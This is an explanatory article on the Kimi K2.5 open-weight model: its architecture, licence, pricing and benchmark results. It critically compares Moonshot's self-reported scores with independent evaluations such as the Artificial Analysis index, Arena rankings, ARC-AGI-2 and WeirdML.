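# Kimi K2.5: independent tests and reception in early 2026

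## What Moonshot released and what it claimed

Kimi K2.5 is an AI model for text, images and video that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 27 January 2026. It is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies. It is also open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its trained parameters (the "weights") and run them. In its release announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot called it the most powerful open-source model to date. According to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Gets More Into Agents With New Model* (2026), Moonshot presented it as good at tasks from coding to essay writing. Moonshot compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then the strongest US models, whose weights are not public. Moonshot has since replaced K2.5 with K2.6 and K3.

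Kimi K2.5 is open-source only in a loose sense. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry lists the finished weights but no training code and no weights for the base model (the model before its final rounds of training). *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Moonshot did not disclose the training data either.

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 with three fellow alumni of Tsinghua University, according to The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI?* (2025), and the company announced its chatbot, Kimi, that October. Kimi attracted many users in 2024 with its handling of long texts. In January 2025, DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released its low-cost R1 model, and Kimi's app fell from third to seventh place in monthly active users. Reuters' *China's Moonshot AI releases open-source model to reclaim market position*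 (2025) treated Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, as an attempt to regain its position.

K2 had about a trillion parameters and handled only text. It answered without a separate reasoning stage, and The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* compared it with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. K2 Thinking followed on 6 November 2025. Moonshot trained it to reason in writing before answering and to use tools such as web search as it reasoned. It could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, according to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*. K2.5 stayed the same size and added vision.

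### The model

Language models read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. K2.5 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, in which most of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report by Moonshot's model developers, the Kimi Team, lists 1.04 trillion parameters in total and 384 experts, of which 8 work on any one token, so about 32 billion parameters are active at a time. K2.5 therefore does only as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model, but the machine running it needs enough memory for all the experts because the next token may use any of them.

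Moonshot built K2.5 by taking K2 near the end of its initial training on 15 trillion tokens of text and training it further on roughly another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. A vision encoder of 400 million parameters turns pictures and video frames into a form the language model can process. In a trial with a fixed budget of tokens, the Kimi Team found that adding a small share of visual material from the start worked slightly better than adding a large share late, as developers often do. The trial model scored 43.8 on visual reasoning with 10% visual material throughout training, against 39.0 when visual material made up half of the last fifth. The early approach improved text reasoning much less, from 57.8 to 58.5. The team then fine-tuned K2.5 on answers that it says came from K2, K2 Thinking and in-house expert models, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards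 a model for good results.

The K2.5 download is about 595 GB, while a trillion parameters would take up about two terabytes at the common 16 bits each. The download is smaller because Moonshot stores the experts' parameters at 4 bits. According to Moonshot AI's model card, the company used the same method for K2 Thinking. For that model, it rounded the parameters during the last phase of training so that the model could adapt, and reported that text generation was about twice as fast. Even so, few people can run K2.5 at home. In *Kimi K2.5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) suggested using two Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each, at $10,000 per computer.

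The context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, is 262,144 tokens (usually written 256K), or nearly 200,000 English words. The user's request, any documents, the model's own reasoning and its tools' output must all fit into it. A long web search can fill it, which matters for one of the scores below.

Kimi.com offered K2.5 in four modes at launch. In instant mode the model answers directly, and in thinking mode it writes out its reasoning first. In the other two it works as an agent, which means it runs in a loop where it calls a tool such as a browser or a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next. The software that runs this loop and supplies the tools and instructions is called the harness. Moonshot labelled the last mode, Agent Swarm, a beta. In this mode one instance of the model, the orchestrator, divides a task among up to 100 subagents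 that work in parallel. Moonshot trained the model to do this with reinforcement learning.

### Licence and price

Moonshot released K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with one added clause. If a commercial product uses the model or anything derived from it, and has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, the company must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in the product's user interface.

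Moonshot had introduced this clause with K2, and it immediately caused an argument. Stefano Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, raised it on a mailing list of the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the usual definition of open source. "Badgeware" is software whose licence requires users to show the author's name or logo. Simon Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, judged the licence "not quite open source". Moonshot kept the clause until K3, for which it changed the terms in July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

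Most users send requests to a server through an API, an interface for programs, and pay by the token instead of downloading the weights. Moonshot AI's *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.5 Pricing* lists $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens. The input price falls to $0.10 per million tokens if the server has cached the same text from an earlier request. A request with 100,000 uncached input tokens and 10,000 output tokens thus costs 9 cents.

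The announcement promised strong performance "at a fraction of the cost". The price per token only partly supports that claim, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. The Kimi Team reported that K2.5 used an average of 25,000 output tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, compared with 15,000 for Gemini 3 Pro. On a set of science questions, K2.5 averaged 14,000 and Gemini 3 Pro 8,000.

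### The headline scores

The results below, in per cent, come from a table of about fifty rows in the technical report and include those Moonshot emphasized most.

| Test | What it measures | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert-level questions in over 100 subjects | 30.1 | 34.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | The same, with web search and code | 50.2 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 45.8 |
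| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 60.6 | 65.8 | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| BrowseComp, with context management | The same, with a way to carry on when the window fills | 74.9 | – | 57.8 | 59.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software projects | 76.8 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 87.6 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics for US school students | 96.1 | 100 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
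| MMMU-Pro | Questions in many disciplines that depend on images | 78.5 | 79.5 | 74.0 | 81.0 |

K2.5 led on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and on BrowseComp with context management. At least one US model, usually GPT-5.2 or Gemini, beat it on every other benchmark in the table, and it came last of the four on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Tools added 20 points to its score on that exam but only 8 to Gemini's. The most likely explanation is that K2.5 was very good at looking things up but had less stored knowledge. That would also fit its score of 36.9% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, which was about half of Gemini's 72.1%.

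On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, K2.5 scored 4 points below Claude and slightly above Gemini. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 50.8% and Claude 59.3%, with the other two models in between. Moonshot ran that test with thinking switched off because the model's way of handling long reasoning did not work with the test's standard harness, so the score may understate its ability.

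Some of the gaps are too small to be meaningful. An AIME paper has fifteen questions, so the 1.1-point gap between K2.5 and Gemini is a fraction of one question.

### Why the table needs outside checks

Moonshot's scores can mislead even if it reported them honestly, because a developer chooses the settings, the tests and the rival models, and each choice can change the result by more than the gaps people argue about. An outside test of an earlier Moonshot model did come close to the company's own result. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured K2 Thinking at 22.3% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, while Moonshot's figure for the text questions was 23.9%.

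K2 Thinking also provides the clearest example of how a setting can affect a score. With tools, it scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam when Moonshot AI blocked its access to Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets and where a searching model might find the exam's answers. Without the block it scored 51.3%. That 6.4-point difference is larger than K2.5's 4.4-point lead over Gemini on the same exam. Moonshot deserves credit for blocking the site for K2.5 too, but it did not run rival models on this exam. It took their scores from published sources, as it did for every rival figure in the table above except GPT-5.2's on MMMU-Pro, so the models were tested in different harnesses.

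Moonshot's use of settings is more questionable on BrowseComp. With context management, the harness discarded the accumulated history whenever it passed a limit, so the model could keep searching after it would otherwise have run out of room. This raised K2.5's score from 60.6% to 74.9%. In the text of the technical report, the Kimi Team compare the 74.9% with 37.0% for Claude and 37.8% for Gemini, both without context management, although their own table lists 57.8% and 59.2% for the two models with it. When both models use it, K2.5's lead over Gemini is about 16 points rather than 37, which is still large. The table has no separate figure for GPT-5.2 with context management, and in the only matched comparison K2.5 trails it by 60.6% to 65.8%.

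Moonshot reported that K2.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five runs, and that the model did best with thinking off. Moonshot used its own harness, with six simple tools and prompts tailored to the tasks, so a developer who uses a Kimi model in another harness has no particular reason to expect the same score. On the image tests that Moonshot ran itself, GPT-5.2 returned nothing after three retries in about a tenth of cases, and Moonshot counted those as wrong answers. The company says these scores probably underestimate GPT-5.2, so that model's true lead on MMMU-Pro is likely larger than the one point reported.

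Moonshot's announcement relied partly on benchmarks that nobody else could run, including Kimi Code Bench for programming and two internal tests of office work. Moonshot also created WorldVQA, a public test of visual knowledge on which K2.5 came second, just behind Gemini. Developers can train for well-known public tests, deliberately or not, and scores then rise faster than the ability to do new tasks, a problem known as benchmark overfitting. Readers cannot tell from Moonshot's table whether this happened with K2.5, because checking requires testing the model on problems it has not seen before.

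Moonshot's choice of rivals was mostly fair. It compared K2.5 with the newest US models, running them or quoting their scores at high reasoning settings. However, it left GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.2, out of the main table and included it only in a separate comparison with the agent swarm. There, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 77.9% on BrowseComp, above the 74.9% that K2.5 reached as a single agent.

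Because K2.5 is an open-weight model, any company with enough hardware can serve it. Some do so less accurately than others, so a poor result in an outside test may be the host's fault. Moonshot AI recommended its own API to anyone who wanted to reproduce its scores and published a tool for checking other hosts.

Many outside comparisons also dispense with right answers altogether. A person, or another model acting as judge, sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and a formula borrowed from chess turns thousands of such picks into an Elo rating for each model. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If d is the first model's rating minus the second's, then

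expected win rate of the first model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If one model is rated 1450 and another 1350, then d is 100, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. Judges should therefore prefer the higher-rated model in about 64 of every 100 comparisons, and the lower-rated one in the other 36.

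## Rankings by Artificial Analysis and Arena

Artificial Analysis, the firm that had checked K2 Thinking's exam score, tested K2.5 and published the results on release day. In thinking mode, K2.5 scored 47 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, more than any other open-weight model at the time. Only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Arena (formerly LMArena), a website that ranks models by its visitors' votes, also placed K2.5 near the top in its first weeks. Moonshot did not choose the tasks or the competing models in these rankings, so the rankings avoid some of the problems with Moonshot's own table.

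### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index shortly before K2.5 came out. The index combines ten tests in four categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. Two of the tests, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA-Diamond, also appear in Moonshot's table. Terminal-Bench Hard consists of command-line tasks, and SciCode of programming problems from the sciences. In τ²-Bench Telecom, the model helps a customer with a technical fault. AA-LCR tests reasoning over long texts, and IFBench measures how closely a model follows instructions. CritPt contains 71 unpublished, research-level physics problems. GDPval-AA covers office work, and AA-Omniscience covers factual knowledge.

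Each category counts for a quarter of the index, however many tests it contains. VentureBeat reported that AA-Omniscience makes up an eighth of the total, split equally between giving right answers and avoiding wrong ones.

A score of 47 is better than it looks because Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in version 4.0, replacing three that the leading models had nearly mastered. The best score fell from 73 to 50 as a result, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. On CritPt, even GPT-5.2 solved fewer than 12% of the problems.

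The table below compares K2.5 with three US models and with GLM-4.7, the previous open-weight leader, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Most of the other models' figures come from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article that predates K2.5 and covers the new version of the index. GLM-4.7's knowledge score comes from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026).

| Model | Intelligence Index v4.0 | GDPval-AA (Elo) | AA-Omniscience Index | Hallucination rate |
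|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 1428 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | 1399 | 10 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | below 1309 | 13 | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 1309 | −11 | 64% |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 1185 | −36 | – |

The Decoder gave GPT-5.2's score as 50, so the published figures can differ by a point. GMT8 Press' short news item *Kimi K2.5 reaches the top of the global open source rankings* (2026) placed K2.5 fifth overall, so four models from the three US companies ranked ahead of it.

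The one-point gap between the rounded scores of K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is too close to the index's margin of error to settle which model was better. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis had run some models more than ten times and put the index's 95% confidence interval at less than ±1%. If the measurement were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. K2.5's five-point lead over GLM-4.7 is well outside that margin. However, the margin only covers variation from rerunning the same ten tests, and a different choice of tests could change the order.

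Artificial Analysis tests all the models in its index with the same prompts and tools (a command line and web access), unlike the rival scores in Moonshot's table, which were not all produced under the same conditions. Benchmark overfitting could still inflate scores on the index, because it includes well-known tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA-Diamond.

The index also leaves out image input, K2.5's main new feature. Artificial Analysis tested it separately, and K2.5 scored 75% on MMMU-Pro, 3.5 points less than in Moonshot's own test. The firm placed it slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro and level with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to the firm, this was the first time the leading open-weight model could take images as input, which GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 could not do.

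### Office work

GDPval-AA uses tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations in nine industries. The model has to produce what a professional would hand in, such as a presentation, a spreadsheet or a written analysis. It runs as an agent in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's harness, with a command line and a web browser. Gemini 3 Pro then compares pairs of submissions without being shown which model produced each, and Artificial Analysis converts the results, including ties, into Elo ratings.

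K2.5's rating of 1309 put it behind only OpenAI and Anthropic models. Artificial Analysis said that this implied a win rate of 66% against GLM-4.7. Solving the Elo formula for the difference between the two ratings gives K2.5's lead:

d = 400 × log₁₀(0.66 / 0.34) ≈ 115 points

GLM-4.7 would then have had about 1194 points. That is close to the 1185 in the table, which dates from a few weeks earlier.

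K2.5 still trailed the leaders on office work. By the same formula, the ratings in the table give it an expected win rate of about 34% against GPT-5.2 and 37% against Claude Opus 4.5. On the overall index it was only four and two points behind them, respectively, which understates the gap on office work.

The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, does not seem to have favoured its own work much, since K2.5 finished above it. But a model may rate a polished slide deck highly despite a wrong figure in it, and an accountant or a nurse might have chosen differently. In June 2026 the firm replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of models and fixed human performance at 1000 points, as Artificial Analysis (2026) announced with version 4.1 of the index. K2.5's score of 1309 comes from the older scale, which had no human reference point. It shows that K2.5 did better office work than most other models,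 but not whether an employer would have accepted the work.

### Knowledge and guessing

K2.5 did worst relative to the US models on AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* that an automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Artificial Analysis also tested the questions on models from many leading companies to make sure they were hard enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partly correct, and "I'm not certain" counts as no attempt.

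The models must answer from memory, without tools. They are told in the prompt to answer only if confident, because declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades the replies.

The firm publishes two figures that are easy to confuse. If c is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly and w the percentage that it answers wrongly, then

AA-Omniscience Index = c − w

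hallucination rate = w / (100 − c)

The second formula leaves out the questions the model got right. It gives the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

K2.5 had an index of −11 and a hallucination rate of 64%, and these two numbers are enough to work out the rest. From the first formula, w = c + 11. Putting that into the second gives

c + 11 = 0.64 × (100 − c)

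so 1.64c = 53, and c is about 32. K2.5 thus answered about 32% of the questions correctly and 43% wrongly. On the other 24% or so it mostly declined, although that remainder also includes the partly correct answers. (The percentages fall short of 100 because of rounding.) *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* gives the rate more exactly as 64.6%, which changes the result very little.

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* wrongly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It also reports that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that definition, Gemini's correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the total. Gemini actually gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not get right, or about 40% of all questions.

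Artificial Analysis called K2.5's rate "comparatively low", and it was lower than K2 Thinking's 74% and Gemini 3 Pro's 88%. But other models did much better. VentureBeat listed 51% for GPT-5.1 and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Jackson and colleagues had measured 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model with little knowledge that often declined to answer when it lacked the information.

The result can just as reasonably be seen as a weakness. K2.5 gave more wrong answers than right ones, even though the prompt had invited it to decline. It had a lower hallucination rate than Gemini but still gave wrong answers to more of the questions, 43% compared with about 40%, because Gemini answered more of them correctly.

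The firm deliberately chose questions that leading models find difficult, so the result does not mean that K2.5 would get 43% of everyday questions wrong. It is better evidence of how much factual knowledge K2.5 had stored. K2.5 answered 32% correctly, against 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for Gemini 3 Pro, which fits the low SimpleQA score that Moonshot itself reported. Using K2.5 without its search tools was therefore riskier than using either of those models.

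The hallucination rate has a weight of 6.25% in the overall index, so the drop from K2 Thinking's 74% to K2.5's 64% raised the score by only about 0.6 of a point.

### The bill for the tests

Artificial Analysis also calculates the cost of running the whole index once at a model's list prices. K2.5 cost $371. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each cost more than four times as much, while DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b each cost less than a fifth as much. K2.5 was therefore cheap for its score, but buyers who could accept a lower score had much cheaper options.

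Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* puts the model's total output at 89 million tokens. About 82 million of these were reasoning and only about 7 million were answers. At $3.00 per million tokens, the output accounts for $267 of the bill. The remaining $104 would cover about 173 million input tokens at $0.60 per million. Much of that input is probably repeated, because an agent processes its earlier steps and tool results again at each step.

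The firm called K2.5's token use "moderate" in its launch report but calls the model "very verbose" on its model page. It used a different comparison group for each. In the launch report, it compared K2.5 with models that had similar scores. K2 Thinking had used about 95 million reasoning tokens and GLM-4.7 about 160 million. On the model page, it compares K2.5 with all open-weight models of more than 150 billion parameters, whatever their score and whether or not they reason before answering, and gives a median of 15 million tokens. Models that answer directly write far fewer tokens, so including them makes the median much lower. K2.5 wrote about six times that median in total, but its answers alone came to less than half of it.

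The first comparison is more useful to someone choosing between models of about K2.5's ability, while the second would matter to someone unsure whether they need a reasoning model at all.

### Arena's votes

On Arena, visitors type their own requests and vote between two responses without seeing the models' names. Arena turns the votes into ratings by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a strength so that the differences between strengths best fit the observed wins and losses. The ratings can be read like Elo ratings.

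Every rating has a margin of error, because a different set of voters would have produced slightly different results. Arena estimates this margin by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample from the existing votes, in which some votes appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the ratings each time. The spread of the results shows how much a rating depends on chance. The margin shrinks as more votes come in.

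The site has separate rankings for different kinds of work. In Code Arena, models build web applications by creating, editing and running files. People then compare how well the results work, how easy they are to use and how closely they follow the request, TestingCatalog reported when the ranking started in November 2025. Other rankings cover text conversations and questions about images.

Arena's Code Arena ranking of 1 February 2026 placed K2.5's thinking mode fifth out of 37 models with a rating of 1447, a result that was widely repeated. The rating was based on only 1,488 votes and had a margin of ±16 (1431 to 1463), so Arena gave a range of second to seventh place. The top model, from Anthropic, was clearly ahead at 1500 ± 9. The next three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had intervals that overlapped with K2.5's, as did the two models directly below it. MiniMax's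 model, in eighth place at 1409 ± 9, was clearly behind.

The table shows K2.5's thinking mode on the dates for which Arena's own figures are available. The later code results are from Arena's rankings of 9 and 12 February. The image results are from the Vision Arena page of 6 February and its update of 15 February, and the text result is from the Text Arena page of 10 June.

| Ranking | Date in 2026 | Place | Rating | Votes for or against K2.5 |
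|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 February | 5th | 1447 ± 16 | 1,488 |
| Code | 9 February | 7th | 1446 ± 12 | 2,495 |
| Code | 12 February | 8th | 1447 ± 12 | 2,916 |
| Vision | 6 February | 6th | 1251 ± 13 | 2,979 |
| Vision | 15 February | 8th | 1248 ± 12 | 4,134 |
| Text | 10 June | 44th | 1450 ± 4 | 44,488 |

K2.5 fell three places in Code Arena within eleven days because newer models entered the ranking above it, while its own rating did not change. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were added on 6 and 9 February, and they soon had ratings of about 1560. K2.5's expected win rate against the top model fell from 42% on 1 February to 33% by 12 February.

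In the code ranking on 12 February, K2.5's instant mode had a rating of 1423 ± 15, 24 points below thinking mode. The two intervals overlap slightly, and the gap corresponds to an expected win rate of only 53% for thinking mode. Moonshot's older model was further behind, at 1336 points, so voters should have preferred K2.5's thinking mode to it about 65% of the time.

In the vision ranking, K2.5 was the highest-ranked open-weight model on both dates, and on 6 February it was within six points of the two OpenAI models and the Google model immediately above it. Ratings are not comparable across rankings, so its 1251 for images does not show that it was worse at images than at code.

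GMT8 Press reported on 28 January that K2.5 was the top open-weight model for text, behind closed models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but gave no rating. By June, K2.5 ranked 44th of 366 models, with a rating of 1450 and enough votes to reduce the margin of error to ±4.

### What the voters could judge

The votes show which response people preferred for their own requests. Developers cannot prepare for these requests as they can for a published exam. The votes are good evidence of whether a web page looks right and does what the user asked. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* says that such votes reward skill at building an appealing application that works as intended.

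A voter who tries a new page for a few minutes is much less likely to notice a security hole, or code that another programmer will struggle to extend. Most coding jobs also involve changing existing software, and a ranking of newly built web applications is weak evidence of how well a model does this. In the text ranking, people often ask about things they do not know, so a confident wrong answer may win the vote. AA-Omniscience penalized K2.5 for such answers.

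Arena filters out votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, and removes users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. In May 2026 it reported that voters in a new type of comparison tended to favour the response on the left, and corrected the ratings for this. The correction came too late to affect K2.5's February rankings, although the June text rating may include votes from these comparisons.

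The two organizations' results differ most on how far K2.5 was ahead of GLM-4.7, the previous open-weight leader. On GDPval-AA, where Gemini judged office documents, K2.5 was clearly better, with a lead of about 115 points. In Code Arena on 1 February, it led by six points (1447 to 1441), which is well within the margin of error and corresponds to a win rate of 51%. People who wanted a web application therefore had almost no reason to prefer it. The difference may come from the tasks or from the judges, and these results are not enough to tell the two effects apart.

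### GLM-5 and the later versions of the index

K2.5 was the leading open-weight model on the Intelligence Index for fifteen days, until Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026. GLM-5 scored 50 on the same version of the index (4.0), three points more than K2.5. It scored 1412 on GDPval-AA, which gives it an expected win rate of 64% against K2.5. On the AA-Omniscience Index it scored −1, mainly because it declined to answer much more often than GLM-4.7 had.

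GLM-5 also took over first place among open models in Text Arena, with 1452 points and eleventh place overall, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. In Code Arena it led K2.5 by 1449 points to 1447 on 12 February, a gap too small to tell them apart. Artificial Analysis still considered K2.5 the leading open-weight model with image input, because GLM-5 could only handle text. K2.5 was also cheaper to test, at $371 compared with about $547 for GLM-5.

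K2.5's score can be compared with GLM-5's because both models were tested on the same version of the index, but it can't be compared directly with scores from later versions. In June 2026, version 4.1 introduced harder versions of three tests, dropped IFBench and changed the weights. K2.5's successor, K2.6, scored 54 points on version 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026), but 43 on version 4.1. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced more tests and increased the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%, partly to make the index harder to game. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes version 5.0.1, which has nine tests, most of them new or substantially revised.

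K2.5's entry has changed accordingly. By October 2026 the Portuguese version of its page, Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning)*, gave it an estimated 23 points, down from the original 47, although the model itself had not changed. The median for open-weight models of similar size had also fallen, from 26 to 19, even though newer and better models had joined the group.

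## Tests on unfamiliar problems

Some evaluators keep their problems secret or invent unfamiliar kinds of problem, so that developers cannot easily prepare for them. If a model does about as well on these as on well-known tests, its scores on the well-known tests probably reflect general ability. Benchmark overfitting is one possible reason for a model to do much worse on the unfamiliar problems. K2.5 did much worse than the leading US models on two such tests, ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML.

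### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle collections that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019 and the organization ARC Prize now runs. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that each puzzle begins with a few pairs of grids, typically three. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and models receive as numbers. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A simple rule might be to recolour the largest shape. The model has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid with every cell correct.

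Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old solutions should not help. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, that children usually have by age four, and no language or specialist knowledge. ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, came out in early 2025. At least two members of the public solved each of its puzzles, though the average test-taker scored 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

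ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 120 puzzles. It does not publish them, but it has to send them to the developers' servers to run the test, so they could leak. It keeps a second set of 120 fully private for entries to its annual competition.

On 2 March 2026, ARC Prize published semi-private test results for K2.5 and three other Chinese open-weight models, as reported in Blockchain.News' *ARC-AGI-2 Results* (2026). The table compares them with two US models that ARC Prize tested in late 2025. The Gemini figures come from Chollet and colleagues, and the Claude figures from ARC Prize's review of the 2025 competition. The last column, cost divided by score, is approximate.

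| Model | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | $0.28 | $2.30 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 5% | $0.17 | $3.40 |
| GLM-5 | 5% | $0.27 | $5.40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | $0.12 | $3.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (up to 64,000 thinking tokens) | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.90 |

K2.5 solved the most puzzles of the Chinese models, but Claude solved about three times as many. K2.5 also cost the least per solved puzzle, although it left 88% of the puzzles unsolved.

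With 120 puzzles, 12% is only about 14 correct answers, so luck matters. The standard error, a measure of how much a score would typically vary between equally hard sets of puzzles, is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 120) ≈ 0.03

or 3 percentage points. That gives a 95% range of roughly 6% to 18%. K2.5's deficit of 19 points to Gemini is far too large to be chance. Its lead of 7 points over GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 is close to the limit of what chance could produce.

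ARC Prize noted that all four models scored below the leading labs' models of July 2025. This can only refer to the best models of that time, because K2.5 clearly beat the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 at medium reasoning effort. AI Stats' *ARC AGI 2*, a table of published scores, lists those two at 4.9% and 3%. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, shared the results as evidence that Chinese open-weight models are fragile on tasks unlike those they were trained on.

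These scores are now far below the best. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 60.4% for Moonshot's K3 in July 2026 and 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November.

### WeirdML

In htihle's benchmark *WeirdML*, the model has to do the work of a machine-learning engineer on data it has probably never seen. It receives an explanation of the problem and some example code, and writes a program that trains a small machine-learning system on the data. The program has two minutes to run on a single graphics card with 12 GB of memory. The model then receives the program's output and its accuracy on the test data, and may revise the program up to four times. Only the best submission counts.

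In one task, each example is a set of 512 points. Some trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The program must learn from 1,000 examples to name the shape. In the harder version, the shape also varies in position, size and orientation, so a program that has only learned where the points usually lie will fail. Other tasks involve putting nine shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, or predicting who won a chess game between beginners from the list of moves. Of the 17 tasks, htihle has publicly described only six. A model's results on the same task can vary widely between runs, so htihle normally runs each task at least five times and averages the results.

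K2.5 scored 46% on WeirdML, a set of programming tasks, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Kimi K2.5* (2026). K2 Thinking had scored 43%, Claude Opus 4.5 64%, Gemini 3 Pro 70% and GPT-5.2 72%. Mowshowitz called the comparison "very telling". K2.5 was 24 points behind Gemini on WeirdML but only one point behind on the Intelligence Index, and in Moonshot's own table it was slightly ahead of Gemini on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software.

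The difference in skill is probably larger than the difference in average accuracy, because a program can get some answers right by guessing. Always predicting a win for White gets about 50% on the chess task, and picking one of the five shapes at random gets about 20%.

The test's format may also have lowered K2.5's score. Moonshot built the model to work as an agent, but WeirdML allows only five submissions. When htihle let two later US models work as agents in *Agentic WeirdML*, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.5 points and GPT-5.5 gained 3.3. K2.5 might have gained as well, but it would have needed 18 points to reach Opus 4.5's score on the standard version.

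### Mathematics and private tests

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is the best-known hidden test in mathematics. In early 2026 it had 350 problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. All but 12 were private, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Models could run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem. Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks* reported that Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi models, scored well below GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with a larger gap on harder problems.

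K2.5's successor, K3, showed a similar contrast in July 2026. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included no demanding test of pure mathematics. These results suggest that the pattern was not limited to K2.5.

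Hidden tests also have faults. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so it can see more of the test than Moonshot can. An audit later found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that correcting them raised the scores but changed the rankings little.

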